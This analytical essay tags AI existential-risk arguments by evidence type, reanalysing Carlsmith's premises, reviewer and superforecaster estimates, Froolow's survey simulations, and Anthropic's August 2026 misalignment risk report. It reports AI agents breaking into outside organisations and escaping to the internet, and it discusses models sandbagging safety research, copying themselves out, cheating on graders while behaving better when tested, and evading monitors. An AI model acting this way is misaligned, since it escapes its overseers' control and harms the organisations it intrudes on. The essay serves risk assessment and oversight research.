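The alignment difficulty premise still rests on judgment because it compares two difficulties, and testing one model doesn't measure either of them. If a model misbehaves in 5% of simulated cases, an analyst still needs to know how much effort removing that behaviour would take, and whether anyone would deploy the model without making that effort. Participants in a workshop on *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* suggested splitting the premise into how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems and how hard it is to build aligned ones. *A Review of the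 Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also maps smaller claims to Carlsmith's premises, including the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or deployment. Testers can study that claim directly, so an analyst who wanted more than two extrapolated premises could start there.

New evidence about one premise can also change another. When Carlsmith assigned 0.40 to Alignment difficulty, he took into account that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had far less time, so he would have reason to raise the 0.40 even without new evidence about alignment itself.

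### Whether the 2026 incidents count as high-impact failures

In 2026 Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations during hacking tests, and agents at OpenAI escaped their environment and reached the internet. These incidents are not enough to retag High-impact failure as measured, because the premise has four conditions.

- Deployment: the Claude break-ins happened in tests. The OpenAI agents were running inside the company, which some people would count as deployment.
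- Power-seeking: access to someone else's computers is a form of power. Carlsmith includes power that a system seeks as a means to another end, so an agent that only wanted to finish its task could still qualify.
- Cause: the behaviour has to come from a problem with the system's objectives. A model that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is simulated may instead have made a factual mistake.
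- Scale: the damage has to be around $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. For comparison, Carlsmith puts Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion and the Chernobyl disaster at about $770 billion.

The incidents fell far short of the last condition, so they aren't examples of what the premise describes. An analyst also can't extrapolate from them with any confidence, because the transfer assumption would have to hold from a few break-ins up to a loss larger than Chernobyl's.

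The threshold applies to total damage, so a million incidents costing $1 million each would reach it. But people at the same workshop weren't sure whether spending on defence should count. They also thought a trillion dollars of damage was an awkward intermediate step for some scenarios, such as a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure.

The incidents look more like what Carlsmith calls warning shots. He expected a good number of these before any high-impact failure, and part of his 35% doubt about the premise came from the hope that people would respond to them. The incidents don't clearly raise or lower his 0.65, because they show that misbehaving agents can reach the outside world but also give companies and governments an early chance to act.

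### What reviewers and superforecasters thought

Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith worked (now called Coefficient Giving), asked others to review the report and give their own probabilities. It later paid the company Good Judgment to put the same questions to superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The superforecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform and updated their answers. Carlsmith gives their median answers from May 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

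The table shows the estimates, in percent, from everyone who gave usable numbers for at least five premises. "Overall" is the total each person or group gave. The last column is the product of only the four premises that still rest on judgment.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall | Last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
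| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Superforecasters | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 | 63 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 | 23 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 51 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 | 28 |
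| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00015 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 | 21 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 | 5.0 |

Wallace gave no figure for Catastrophe, so his entry in the last column is calculated as if it were certain. The table omits Soares because he merged several premises in reaching a total of at least 77%, and an anonymous academic because they mostly gave upper or lower limits.

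Two of the overall estimates are well above the product of the probabilities given for the six premises. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave an overall estimate of 65% and said he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Taking medians may explain part of this gap, because the product of six medians needn't equal the median of the individual forecasters' products.

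Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters. Their written arguments hadn't moved him much, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their track record on questions about the distant future. But he accepted that higher numbers from them would have made him more confident, so to be consistent, he had to let their lower numbers reduce his confidence.

### Varying the four judged premises

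To see how much the estimate depends on judgment in December 2026, suppose that Timelines and Incentives are settled and set both to 1. This is slightly too high, but any other constant would change all the results below by the same proportion. Carlsmith's other four numbers then give

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.099

or 9.9%. The next table moves each premise from the lowest to the highest value that anyone gave it, leaving out Thorstad for the moment. The shares come from the formula for the variance of a product.

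| Premise | Lowest and highest value | Estimate | Highest divided by lowest | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment | 0.05 to 0.95 | 1.2% to 23% | 19 | 50% |
| High-impact failure | 0.10 to 0.95 | 1.5% to 14% | 9.5 | 29% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.15 to 0.80 | 3.7% to 20% | 5.3 | 16% |
| Catastrophe | 0.40 to 0.98 | 4.2% to 10% | 2.5 | 5% |
| All four | | 0.03% to 71% | 2,400 | |

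Disempowerment matters most. It also explains most of the gap between Carlsmith and the superforecasters, whose figures for the four premises multiply to 9.9% and 0.29%. Carlsmith's total is 34 times higher because he gives Disempowerment 8 times their probability, High-impact failure 2.6 times and Catastrophe 2.4 times. Alignment difficulty works in the other direction, since the superforecasters put it 1.45 times higher than he does:

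8 × 2.6 × 2.4 / 1.45 ≈ 34

Adding Thorstad's estimates moves Alignment difficulty to first place. He gave it a probability of 0.001, which widens its range to 800-fold and raises its share of the variance to 57%, while Disempowerment's share falls to 35%. A single reviewer can therefore change which premise ranks first. Disempowerment is in the top two with or without Thorstad, so it is a reasonable place to look for evidence.

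The 2,400-fold range exaggerates the disagreement because it combines the lowest answers of different people. The anonymous engineer gave High-impact failure 0.10 but Disempowerment 0.90. Those answers make sense together, since a failure that got past every safeguard would probably be hard to reverse. Keeping each person's answers together gives a range from 0.29% to 63%, or about 217-fold, again excluding Thorstad.

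The same people's products for all six premises range from 0.21% to 44%, a 209-fold difference. The superforecasters and Kokotajlo, at the two ends of that range, gave Timelines and Incentives almost the same combined probability (0.72 and 0.69), so settling those two premises wouldn't have brought their estimates any closer together. Even the strongest evidence that AI has become very capable doesn't address what they disagree about.

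Settling both premises does change the totals of some other reviewers. Wallace's rises from 2% to 21%, mostly because he gave Timelines a probability of only 0.10. The median of the whole table rises from about 3% to about 9%. These totals may differ from what the reviewers would say today, since some may have changed their minds about the other premises. But a low total from 2021 or 2022 may come largely from doubts about Timelines, which is worth checking before quoting it.

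The arguments about Disempowerment mostly concern whether people could correct a large failure. Aschenbrenner thought correction would be relatively easy unless AI progress was very sudden or many systems were deceiving people in a coordinated way. He pointed to competing powers, better cybersecurity, control over computing hardware and help from other AI systems. Kokotajlo thought disempowerment very likely once failures had become that serious. Carlsmith, whose view was in between, saw a big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of all human power, but thought a world with that much damage would already be in a dire position. The 2026 incidents give a little evidence because they show how long companies took to notice and contain their own agents, though those agents were much weaker than the systems in the premise.

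### Uncertainty that seems to make the world safer

*A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* replaces the six probabilities with distributions and lets users start from any reviewer's estimates or from the median across reviewers. Users can also give weight to considerations that the six steps leave out, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe.

The distributions are bell curves on the log-odds scale. When their widths reflect the reviewers' disagreement, half of the distribution for existential catastrophe lies below 1% and a tenth above 15%. Starting from Carlsmith's own numbers and gradually making all six premise probabilities equally uncertain lowers his 5% to a median of about 0.75%.

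The article calls the effect an illusion, and it would be strange if people could make the world safer by becoming less sure of their opinions. When the uncertainties are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so extra uncertainty does not change the mean if each premise's mean stays fixed. In the simulation, the mean fell very slightly because the model holds each premise's median fixed instead. The median of the product falls because most outcomes become lower while a few become much higher.

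The effect reverses if the chain ends in survival, so that catastrophe happens unless people first solve six problems. More uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival and makes catastrophe seem more likely.

### ‘Dissolving’ AI Risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay by a health economist who writes as Froolow, found the same effect and treated it as good news. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in existential risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's steps, except that they assumed artificial general intelligence already existed and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use the system to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gave an overall risk of 18.7%. When the survey asked for that risk directly, the average was 23.2%.

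Froolow then borrowed a method that three researchers had used on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilizations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, then multiplies those answers together. After 5,000 repetitions, just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. The headline figure of 1.6% is a typical value, the geometric mean of the odds, which the computer calculates by converting every product to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting the result back to a probability.

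The result is low because one low answer reduces a product by more than a high answer can offset. Four answers of 60% multiply to 13%. A fifth answer of 10% reduces that to 1.3%, while a fifth answer of 100% leaves it at 13%. Froolow concluded that the risk from out-of-control AI is probably low, but that if it isn't, it is much higher than people expect.

Froolow uses the name Containment for the step about whether AI would gain enough power to disempower humanity. Self-described experts gave this step 76% on average, compared with 57% for all respondents, and that gap accounted for nearly all of the difference between the two groups' overall estimates. The same premise stood out in the reviewers' numbers, even though most of Froolow's respondents were not specialists.

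### Whether the typical value or the mean should guide decisions

Much of the apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from switching between kinds of average. The 18.7% was calculated by averaging the estimates for each step using the geometric mean of odds, then multiplying the results. In the discussion of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a commenter pointed out that the ordinary mean of the simulated products should equal the product of the ordinary means for each step. Froolow checked and got 9.74% for the product of the means, against 9.65% in the simulation. So the mean of these opinions was already about 10%, and the simulation only showed how skewed they are around it.

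Critics argued that anyone who has to make a decision should use the mean. Suppose that a bet has either a 1% or a 49% chance of winning, with both possibilities equally likely. It pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss. The mean chance of winning is 25%, so the average profit is

0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20 = $5

and the bet is worth taking. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a probability of only 9%, which would make the same bet look like an average loss of $11. Someone who relied on the typical value would keep turning down profitable bets.

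The simulation's results raise the same problem. They gave a 7.6% chance of a world in which the risk exceeds 35%. Those worlds alone contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall risk, which exceeds the headline figure.

Froolow replied that the distribution mattered more than the argument over averages. One of the essay's defences uses the example of a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year. The owner then learns that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance and all others have 1%. (The average is 10% if that electrician wired about 18% of the houses.) An owner facing a 1% risk needs to do very little, and one facing a 50% risk should rewire the house, so a plan designed for a 10% risk suits neither.

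The example is sound, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the essay's. An insurer that can't tell the houses apart should still charge for a 10% risk. The spread matters when somebody can find out who did the wiring, because it shows how much an inspection would be worth. Likewise, someone using a misalignment risk estimate should use the mean to decide whether to act now and the spread to choose what evidence to gather.

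### Whether disagreement is uncertainty about one thing

In the house example, there is also a fact about who did the wiring, but it is less clear that a survey of opinions corresponds to any similar fact. One respondent might believe that a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether humanity survives. Another might think that alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Both would give a 50% risk. Froolow's method would treat them identically, although only the second believes that there are safer and more dangerous worlds to tell apart.

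Respondents may also disagree about something that people can influence. If three-quarters of them say alignment will be nearly impossible and the rest say it will be easy, they might disagree about how hard the problem is, or about whether careless companies will be able to build the systems at all, which regulation could change.

The method also assumes that a person's answer to one question is unrelated to their answer to the next. Froolow acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle" if the answers are correlated. Keeping each respondent's answers together raises the typical value from 1.6% to about 2.3%. The lowest answers affect the result much more. When Froolow removed the lowest 10% of answers at another commenter's suggestion, the typical value rose to around 7%, and containment was the only step whose answers still spanned an order of magnitude.

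Some of those low answers may be weak evidence about AI because, as a commenter warned, a survey like this invites the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone with no opinion on any of the six premises could answer 50% to each and get 1.6%, which is coincidentally the essay's headline figure.

### A race against alignment

Both re-runs still multiplied probabilities along a single series of steps, as Carlsmith did. Froolow later used the same survey in a model with a different structure, where the outcome depends on which of three events happens first: AI getting out of control, researchers solving alignment, or an unrelated disaster such as a nuclear war. Either of the last two would prevent an AI catastrophe, so the order of events matters as well as their probabilities.

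The computer drew the dates from respondents' answers and held the probability of each step fixed, so any change in the result came from the timing. The risk from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. About a fifth of respondents expected alignment to be solved before a catastrophe. A model that uses only the medians ignores them, because the median answers put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060.

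Froolow didn't claim that this model was better than Carlsmith's in general. It treats alignment as a single discovery that removes the risk completely, and part of the fall in estimated risk comes from other disasters happening first, which is not reassuring. Still, accounting for the order of events lowered the estimate by a third, a large change that varying the six premises would not have revealed.

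The new tag for Timelines also weakens this result. Froolow found that inventing AI in 2070 instead of 2024 would roughly halve the risk, because researchers would have longer to win the race. Powerful systems are already in use in 2026, so the shorter race applies, and adding time to the model should lower the estimate by less than a third.

### When the experts agree without evidence

The re-runs that use people's answers to set the width of each distribution mistakenly treat agreement as knowledge. Most of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a high probability to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, so *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* fits a narrow curve close to 1. The superforecasters then gave the premise 40%, although nobody had discovered anything new about the consequences of disempowerment. The curve had been narrow mainly because of who had answered. Tagging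 the premise "judged" would have warned readers not to take the reviewers' agreement as evidence.

The reviewers weren't fully independent either, because the report they reviewed contained Carlsmith's own numbers. Four of them gave Incentives exactly his 80%, and Aschenbrenner's figures match his for three premises in a row. These reviewers may have agreed with him, but people who have just read a number tend to stay near it, so the range of opinion in 2021 was probably wider than the table shows.

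The catastrophe premise also rests on a different kind of judgment from the other three. Carlsmith regards it as largely a question of philosophy and ethics, which is partly why he doesn't defer to forecasters on it. Two people could agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about whether a future run by AI systems would be a terrible loss. Experiments can't settle that disagreement, so the premise will stay judged.

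An analyst could therefore stop the chain at Disempowerment and let readers supply their own probability for the last step. Assuming Timelines and Incentives are true, Carlsmith's numbers give a 10.4% chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070, and the superforecasters' give 0.7%. The gap is then 14-fold instead of 34-fold, and the remaining disagreement is about what AI systems and people will do.

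## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, tagged claim by claim

Carlsmith and his reviewers gave every premise a number, but Anthropic rates its claims in words such as "unlikely" and "low". Anyone who wants to vary the claims that rest on judgment must first decide what numbers those words stand for. Anthropic's 186-page August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section has the most formal model. Its assessment is as of July 15, 2026, and covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable system that only Anthropic's staff use.

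### How the risk adds up

The section is about an AI system with powerful access inside an organisation that uses this access to tamper with systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight pathways. A model might do safety research badly on purpose, either broadly or on selected projects. It might plant flaws in code or training data to help future misaligned models. It might copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed on Anthropic's own. It might also undermine research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

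The model of risk is a sum:

total risk = covered risk + risk from uncovered pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or another AI system put there deliberately. Covered risk is itself the sum of three terms, and each term is a product:

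probability × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it probably exists, and "severe" if it could contribute to one of the pathways. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions so narrow that testers could miss them.

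| Source of covered risk | Probability | Expected harm | Left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | High, since staff have seen it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 addresses the uncovered pathways, and Claim 8 addresses engineered misalignment. Claim 1 is not in the table, although most of the table depends on it.

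### Claim 1: models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities

Covert capabilities are abilities to undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on to evaluate its models and limit harm. The models did poorly in tests of whether they can evade oversight.

Claim 1 is tagged "judged" because those tests barely constrain its probability without further argument. Applying the results to real use requires assuming that the models didn't hide their ability during the tests, which is part of what Claim 1 asserts. A model with very strong covert capabilities could score as poorly as a model with none. A second tagger could reasonably choose "extrapolated", because the tests measure the right behaviour and a model would have to go from little covert ability to enough to fool every test without any intermediate version revealing it.

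Anthropic lists as a limitation that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. It also accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 did. Zvi Mowshowitz reviews each claim in a blog post also titled *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so as models improve.

### Claim 2: expected harm from known misalignment is low

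The claim that current models sometimes misbehave is measured, because staff have recorded it in real use. Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour mostly comes from models trying too hard to complete a task, and that it has seen no sign of covert misalignment.

The claim about harm is tagged as judged. No catastrophe has followed, but several of the pathways would do their damage later, for instance through a flaw that only a future model exploits, so a clean record to July 2026 is weak evidence about them. Anthropic also notes that deliberately weak work is hard to detect, and that it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of an incident in which Mythos 5 misbehaved during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute. Those transcripts were still awaiting assessment in September, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

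Mowshowitz finds Claim 2 reasonable if it covers only active, catastrophic harm. He worries that Anthropic takes too much comfort from the idea that the bad behaviour served the task.

### Claim 3: unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely

Anthropic offers four lines of evidence against such misalignment. Earlier Claude models, trained in similar ways, didn't show it (3.1). Models that researchers trained to be pervasively misaligned were easy to recognise (3.2), although Anthropic became less sure of this argument after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The training of the new models probably didn't produce misalignment that appears only in deployment (3.3). The alignment assessment found no such misalignment (3.4). Anthropic considers 3.1 and 3.4 enough to make it "unlikely", and 3.2 and 3.3 enough to make it "somewhat unlikely".

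None of these ratings is as strong as "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. Suppose that experience with earlier models leaves a 10% chance of pervasive misalignment, and that a misaligned model would pass the alignment assessment 20% of the time while a well-behaved one always passes. After a pass, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

But if models can hide misalignment, that could explain both the earlier models' clean record and the new model's clean assessment. A misaligned model would then always pass, and the probability would stay at 10%. Claim 3 is therefore judged, even though 3.1, 3.2 and 3.4 draw on observations.

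Two of the report's limitations apply here. Capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken the comparison with earlier models in 3.1. Models might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would weaken 3.4. Mowshowitz expects sudden changes, because a model that understands the consequences of getting caught might not act until long after it became able to. He also argues that awareness of being tested may undermine an assessment somewhat in general, but would undermine it much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters.

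Mowshowitz also suspects that a company ends up training for whatever it knows it will measure. Claude raised the same concern when Anthropic had it review the risk assessment. Mowshowitz still agrees with Claim 3 overall, assuming Model 2 resembles other Claude models. He thinks pervasive misalignment would probably have been noticeable.

### Claim 4: expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low

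The arguments parallel those for Claim 3, but Anthropic is less confident in them because rarer behaviour is easier to miss. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight pathways, and that current models aren't capable enough. No count determines this probability, so the claim is tagged as judged.

An unfinished experiment described elsewhere in the report shows what such misalignment could look like. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek reward. When a grader or some other idea of reward was present, the model often did whatever would raise its score. Otherwise it looked fairly well aligned. On one set of coding tasks, it cheated much less when told the tasks were a test for cheating. The researchers produced this pattern on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it.

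Anthropic concedes that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 4 is probably true but finds the case for it weak. He also questions whether context-dependent misalignment is any safer than the pervasive kind, because a model could be misaligned only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

### Claims 5 and 6: harm is likely, or somewhat likely, to be mitigated

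For reversible harm inside Anthropic, Claim 5 rests on four premises. A misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of those would happen where monitors could see them, the monitors would flag at least one, and staff would then limit the damage. If monitors flag each attempt with a probability of 0.2, the chance of catching at least one is 89% for ten attempts and 20% for one. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the quality of the monitors, and no test can show how often a future misaligned model would try. Attempts may also fail or succeed together, which would make the 89% too high.

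Staff can measure how much activity the monitors cover and extrapolate the flagging rate from staged tests. Their estimates of the number of attempts and of the response rest on judgment, so Claim 5 as a whole does too. It would be the easiest claim to split into parts. Even the staged tests need careful notes on what they covered. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic issued a correction clarifying that its attackers had tested one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

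Outside evidence on monitoring also depends on Claim 1. METR's June progress report (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting in place of an AI model and got past the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that evading the monitors would be very hard for current models, but this holds only as long as the models can't plan without leaving a visible trace.

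Mowshowitz doubts that a dangerous model's attempts would stand out from the misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. He points out that the company did not notice that its hacking tests had internet access until it searched old transcripts. He is also unconvinced that Anthropic could stop a future model from copying itself elsewhere, or limit the harm afterwards.

Claim 6 concerns pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Anthropic is only mildly confident that it could mitigate the harm, and relies more on such misalignment being very unlikely. Mowshowitz rejects the claim because such misalignment has, by definition, already escaped detection. Claim 6 is tagged as judged, but his argument supports a low probability of mitigation even without data.

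### Claims 7 and 8: what lies outside the covered terms

Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient. It rests on staff having thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe and having an answer for each pathway they found. Mowshowitz replies that having answers to eight foreseen dangers is little evidence about the unforeseen ones, because nobody prepared for those. The definition of misalignment also leaves out honest mistakes. He thinks most of the harm in the OpenAI incidents, including damage to the company's own training process, was incidental, and a model can cause such harm without intending to hurt anyone.

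For Claim 8, Anthropic argues that it would be hard to engineer misalignment that evades detection, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz objects that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse.

Both claims rest on judgment. They matter more than their brief treatment suggests, because the total risk can't be lower than the risk from any one source. Mowshowitz notes that if engineered misalignment alone is a "low" risk, the total can't be "very low".

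### Putting numbers to the words

Anthropic gives no numerical scale, so we chose the ranges below for illustration. "Expected harm" here means the chance of contributing to a catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

| Wording | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | 1% | 0.3% to 3% |
| "Unlikely" | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| "Likely to be mitigated": share left over | 10% | 3% to 30% |
| "Somewhat likely to be mitigated": share left over | 40% | 20% to 80% |
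| "Low" risk or expected harm | 0.3% | 0.1% to 1% |
| "Very low" risk | 0.03% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| Harm from pervasive misalignment (no rating) | 5% | 1% to 25% |

A "medium" risk would be anything from 1% to 10%.

If Claim 1 is false, several of these values are wrong at once. Suppose, again with invented figures, that strong covert capabilities would make pervasive misalignment ten times as likely, multiply the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment by ten, and leave 80% of all harm unmitigated. With a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the covered terms are as follows.

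| Source of risk | Claim 1 true (90%) | Claim 1 false (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | 0.03% | 0.24% |
| Unknown pervasive | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Unknown context-dependent | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Covered risk | 0.08% | 3.0% |

The overall covered risk is 0.9 × 0.08% + 0.1 × 3.0%, or about 0.38%. Four-fifths of it comes from the one case in ten where Claim 1 fails.

As in the earlier example of agents that can alter the logs, averaging each factor separately and then multiplying the averages would give only half as much, 0.19%. An analyst should therefore draw one value for Claim 1 and carry its effects through every term.

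This calculation assumes that Anthropic's ratings are conditional on Claim 1 holding. If the ratings already account for the chance that Claim 1 fails, the covered risk is 0.08%, nearly five times lower. Anthropic could clarify in one sentence which meaning it intended.

### Which claims move the total

Adding 0.3% each for Claims 7 and 8 brings the total to 0.98%, just within the "low" range. The next table varies one judgment at a time across its range. The occurrence of known misalignment stays fixed because it is measured.

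| Judgment that moves | Lowest total | Highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Claim 7: uncovered pathways | 0.78% | 1.7% |
| Claim 8: engineered misalignment | 0.78% | 1.7% |
| Claim 4: harm from context-dependent misalignment | 0.80% | 1.6% |
| Claim 1: strong covert capabilities | 0.77% | 1.6% |
| Harm from pervasive misalignment (no rating) | 0.93% | 1.2% |
| Claim 2: harm from known misalignment | 0.94% | 1.1% |
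| Claim 3: pervasive misalignment | 0.94% | 1.1% |
| Claim 5: share left over | 0.94% | 1.1% |
| Claim 6: share left over | 0.97% | 0.99% |
| All of them | 0.23% | 7.3% |

Four judgments, those in Claims 1, 4, 7 and 8, account for most of the movement in the total. Anthropic gives Claim 1 about nine pages, but Claims 4, 7 and 8 get only about five combined. Claim 3, which hardly changes the total, gets twelve. On these numbers, the next report would benefit most from better evidence about context-dependent misalignment and a fuller defence of the two terms outside the covered risk.

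The span for all the judgments together is about 31-fold, far narrower than the spans for the running example and Carlsmith's argument. Claims 7 and 8 each add at least 0.1% regardless of the other claims, which keeps the total from falling very far, so the narrower span doesn't mean the evidence is better. If the second tagger marked Claim 1 as extrapolated and held it at 10%, the range would be 0.30% to 4.6%.

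### Whether "low" survives another translation

The next table compares those central values with a stricter reading and with one based on the middle of the IPCC's ranges for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". All three use the same meaning of "low" risk and the same unrated 5%.

| | Stricter | First translation | IPCC-style |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| "Unlikely" | 1% | 10% | 17% |
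| "Likely to be mitigated": share left over | 3% | 10% | 17% |
| "Somewhat likely to be mitigated": share left over | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Covered risk | 0.05% | 0.38% | 0.98% |
| Total risk | 0.65% | 0.98% | 1.6% |

The rating of "low" holds on the stricter reading but becomes "medium" on the IPCC-style one, and the total isn't "very low" in any column. Anthropic's view that *covered* risk is very low holds only on the stricter reading, unless the ratings already allow for the failure of Claim 1.

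Redefining "low" risk as 0.01% to 0.1% wouldn't preserve the rating, because the first translation would then give a total of about 0.15%, which would count as medium. The terms for known misalignment, context-dependent misalignment and Claims 7 and 8 would shrink tenfold with the new definition. The term for pervasive misalignment wouldn't shrink, because it comes from a probability and a harm that don't depend on how "low" is defined, so the unrated 5% would matter a good deal.

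### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", while maintaining that its arguments probably still supported the old rating. It said it had become less certain after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, and it repeated this explanation in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The explanation describes a loss of support for the estimate more than a new view of the most likely value.

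Such a loss can justify a higher rating by itself. Suppose the median estimate of covered risk is 0.05% and its 90% range extends by a factor of 3 in each direction. If the distribution is lognormal, the mean is about 0.06%, which is "very low" on the scale above. Widening the range to a factor of 10 leaves the median unchanged but raises the mean to 0.13%, which is "low".

Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic also reclassified the February risk as "low" in hindsight. The February models hadn't changed, so the new rating could only reflect a change in what the company knew about them.

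Still, the incidents were probably evidence about the central values too. Models had broken into real organisations, and the company had taken months to find out, which should lower estimates of how quickly it would notice the next problem. Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty alone would justify "low", but he considers "very low" misleading at best and leans towards "medium". He expected stronger arguments, and reading the report's made him slightly less confident that the risk is low.

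### What outside reviewers could add

Three METR staff members reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* is that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

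The reviewers question how Anthropic gets from its claims to the overall rating, but they agree with the rating itself. They saw no evidence beyond the internal report, so their agreement can't change any claim's tag. It is still useful as a second informed judgment of the same material, like a second tagger's.

METR had much more evidence when it reviewed the section on automated research, because Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR also agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This access let METR dispute a specific factual claim while accepting the overall rating.

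### How earlier reports marked their evidence

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) stated that the evidence ran mostly to August 20 of that year, and that later edits clarified the situation at that time rather than adding new safeguards. The note beside a tag should date the evidence in this way, but the report gives only one date for all its evidence. METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could judge what public readers were missing.

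METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks. METR states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where it says so, so readers can tell which conclusions depend on redacted evidence. The three tags don't record this, so the notes beside them should.

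Anthropic's February 2026 report grouped its arguments by source, with one claim for prior expectations and another for the alignment assessment, which made the type of evidence easy to see. The August report groups them by type of misalignment and separates the sources of evidence one level down, within Claims 3 and 4. This arrangement suits a calculation better, and because each sub-claim has its own rating, it comes closer to tagging than the older reports did. But a rating such as "somewhat unlikely" describes how strong a conclusion is, so readers still have to work out whether it rests on data or opinion.

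### Words or numbers

The best argument for verbal ratings is that colleagues can agree on a word when they can't agree on a number. Anthropic admits that its staff have no consensus on how likely the dangers of automated research are, and publishing a figure would hide that disagreement. Verbal ratings also discourage arithmetic that the evidence can't support. The 0.98% total above is less precise than it looks because it comes from invented ranges, and slightly different ranges would have moved it into "medium". Verbal ratings can still rank claims. Under any sensible translation into numbers, Anthropic is more confident that pervasive misalignment is absent than that it could mitigate the harm if such misalignment were present.

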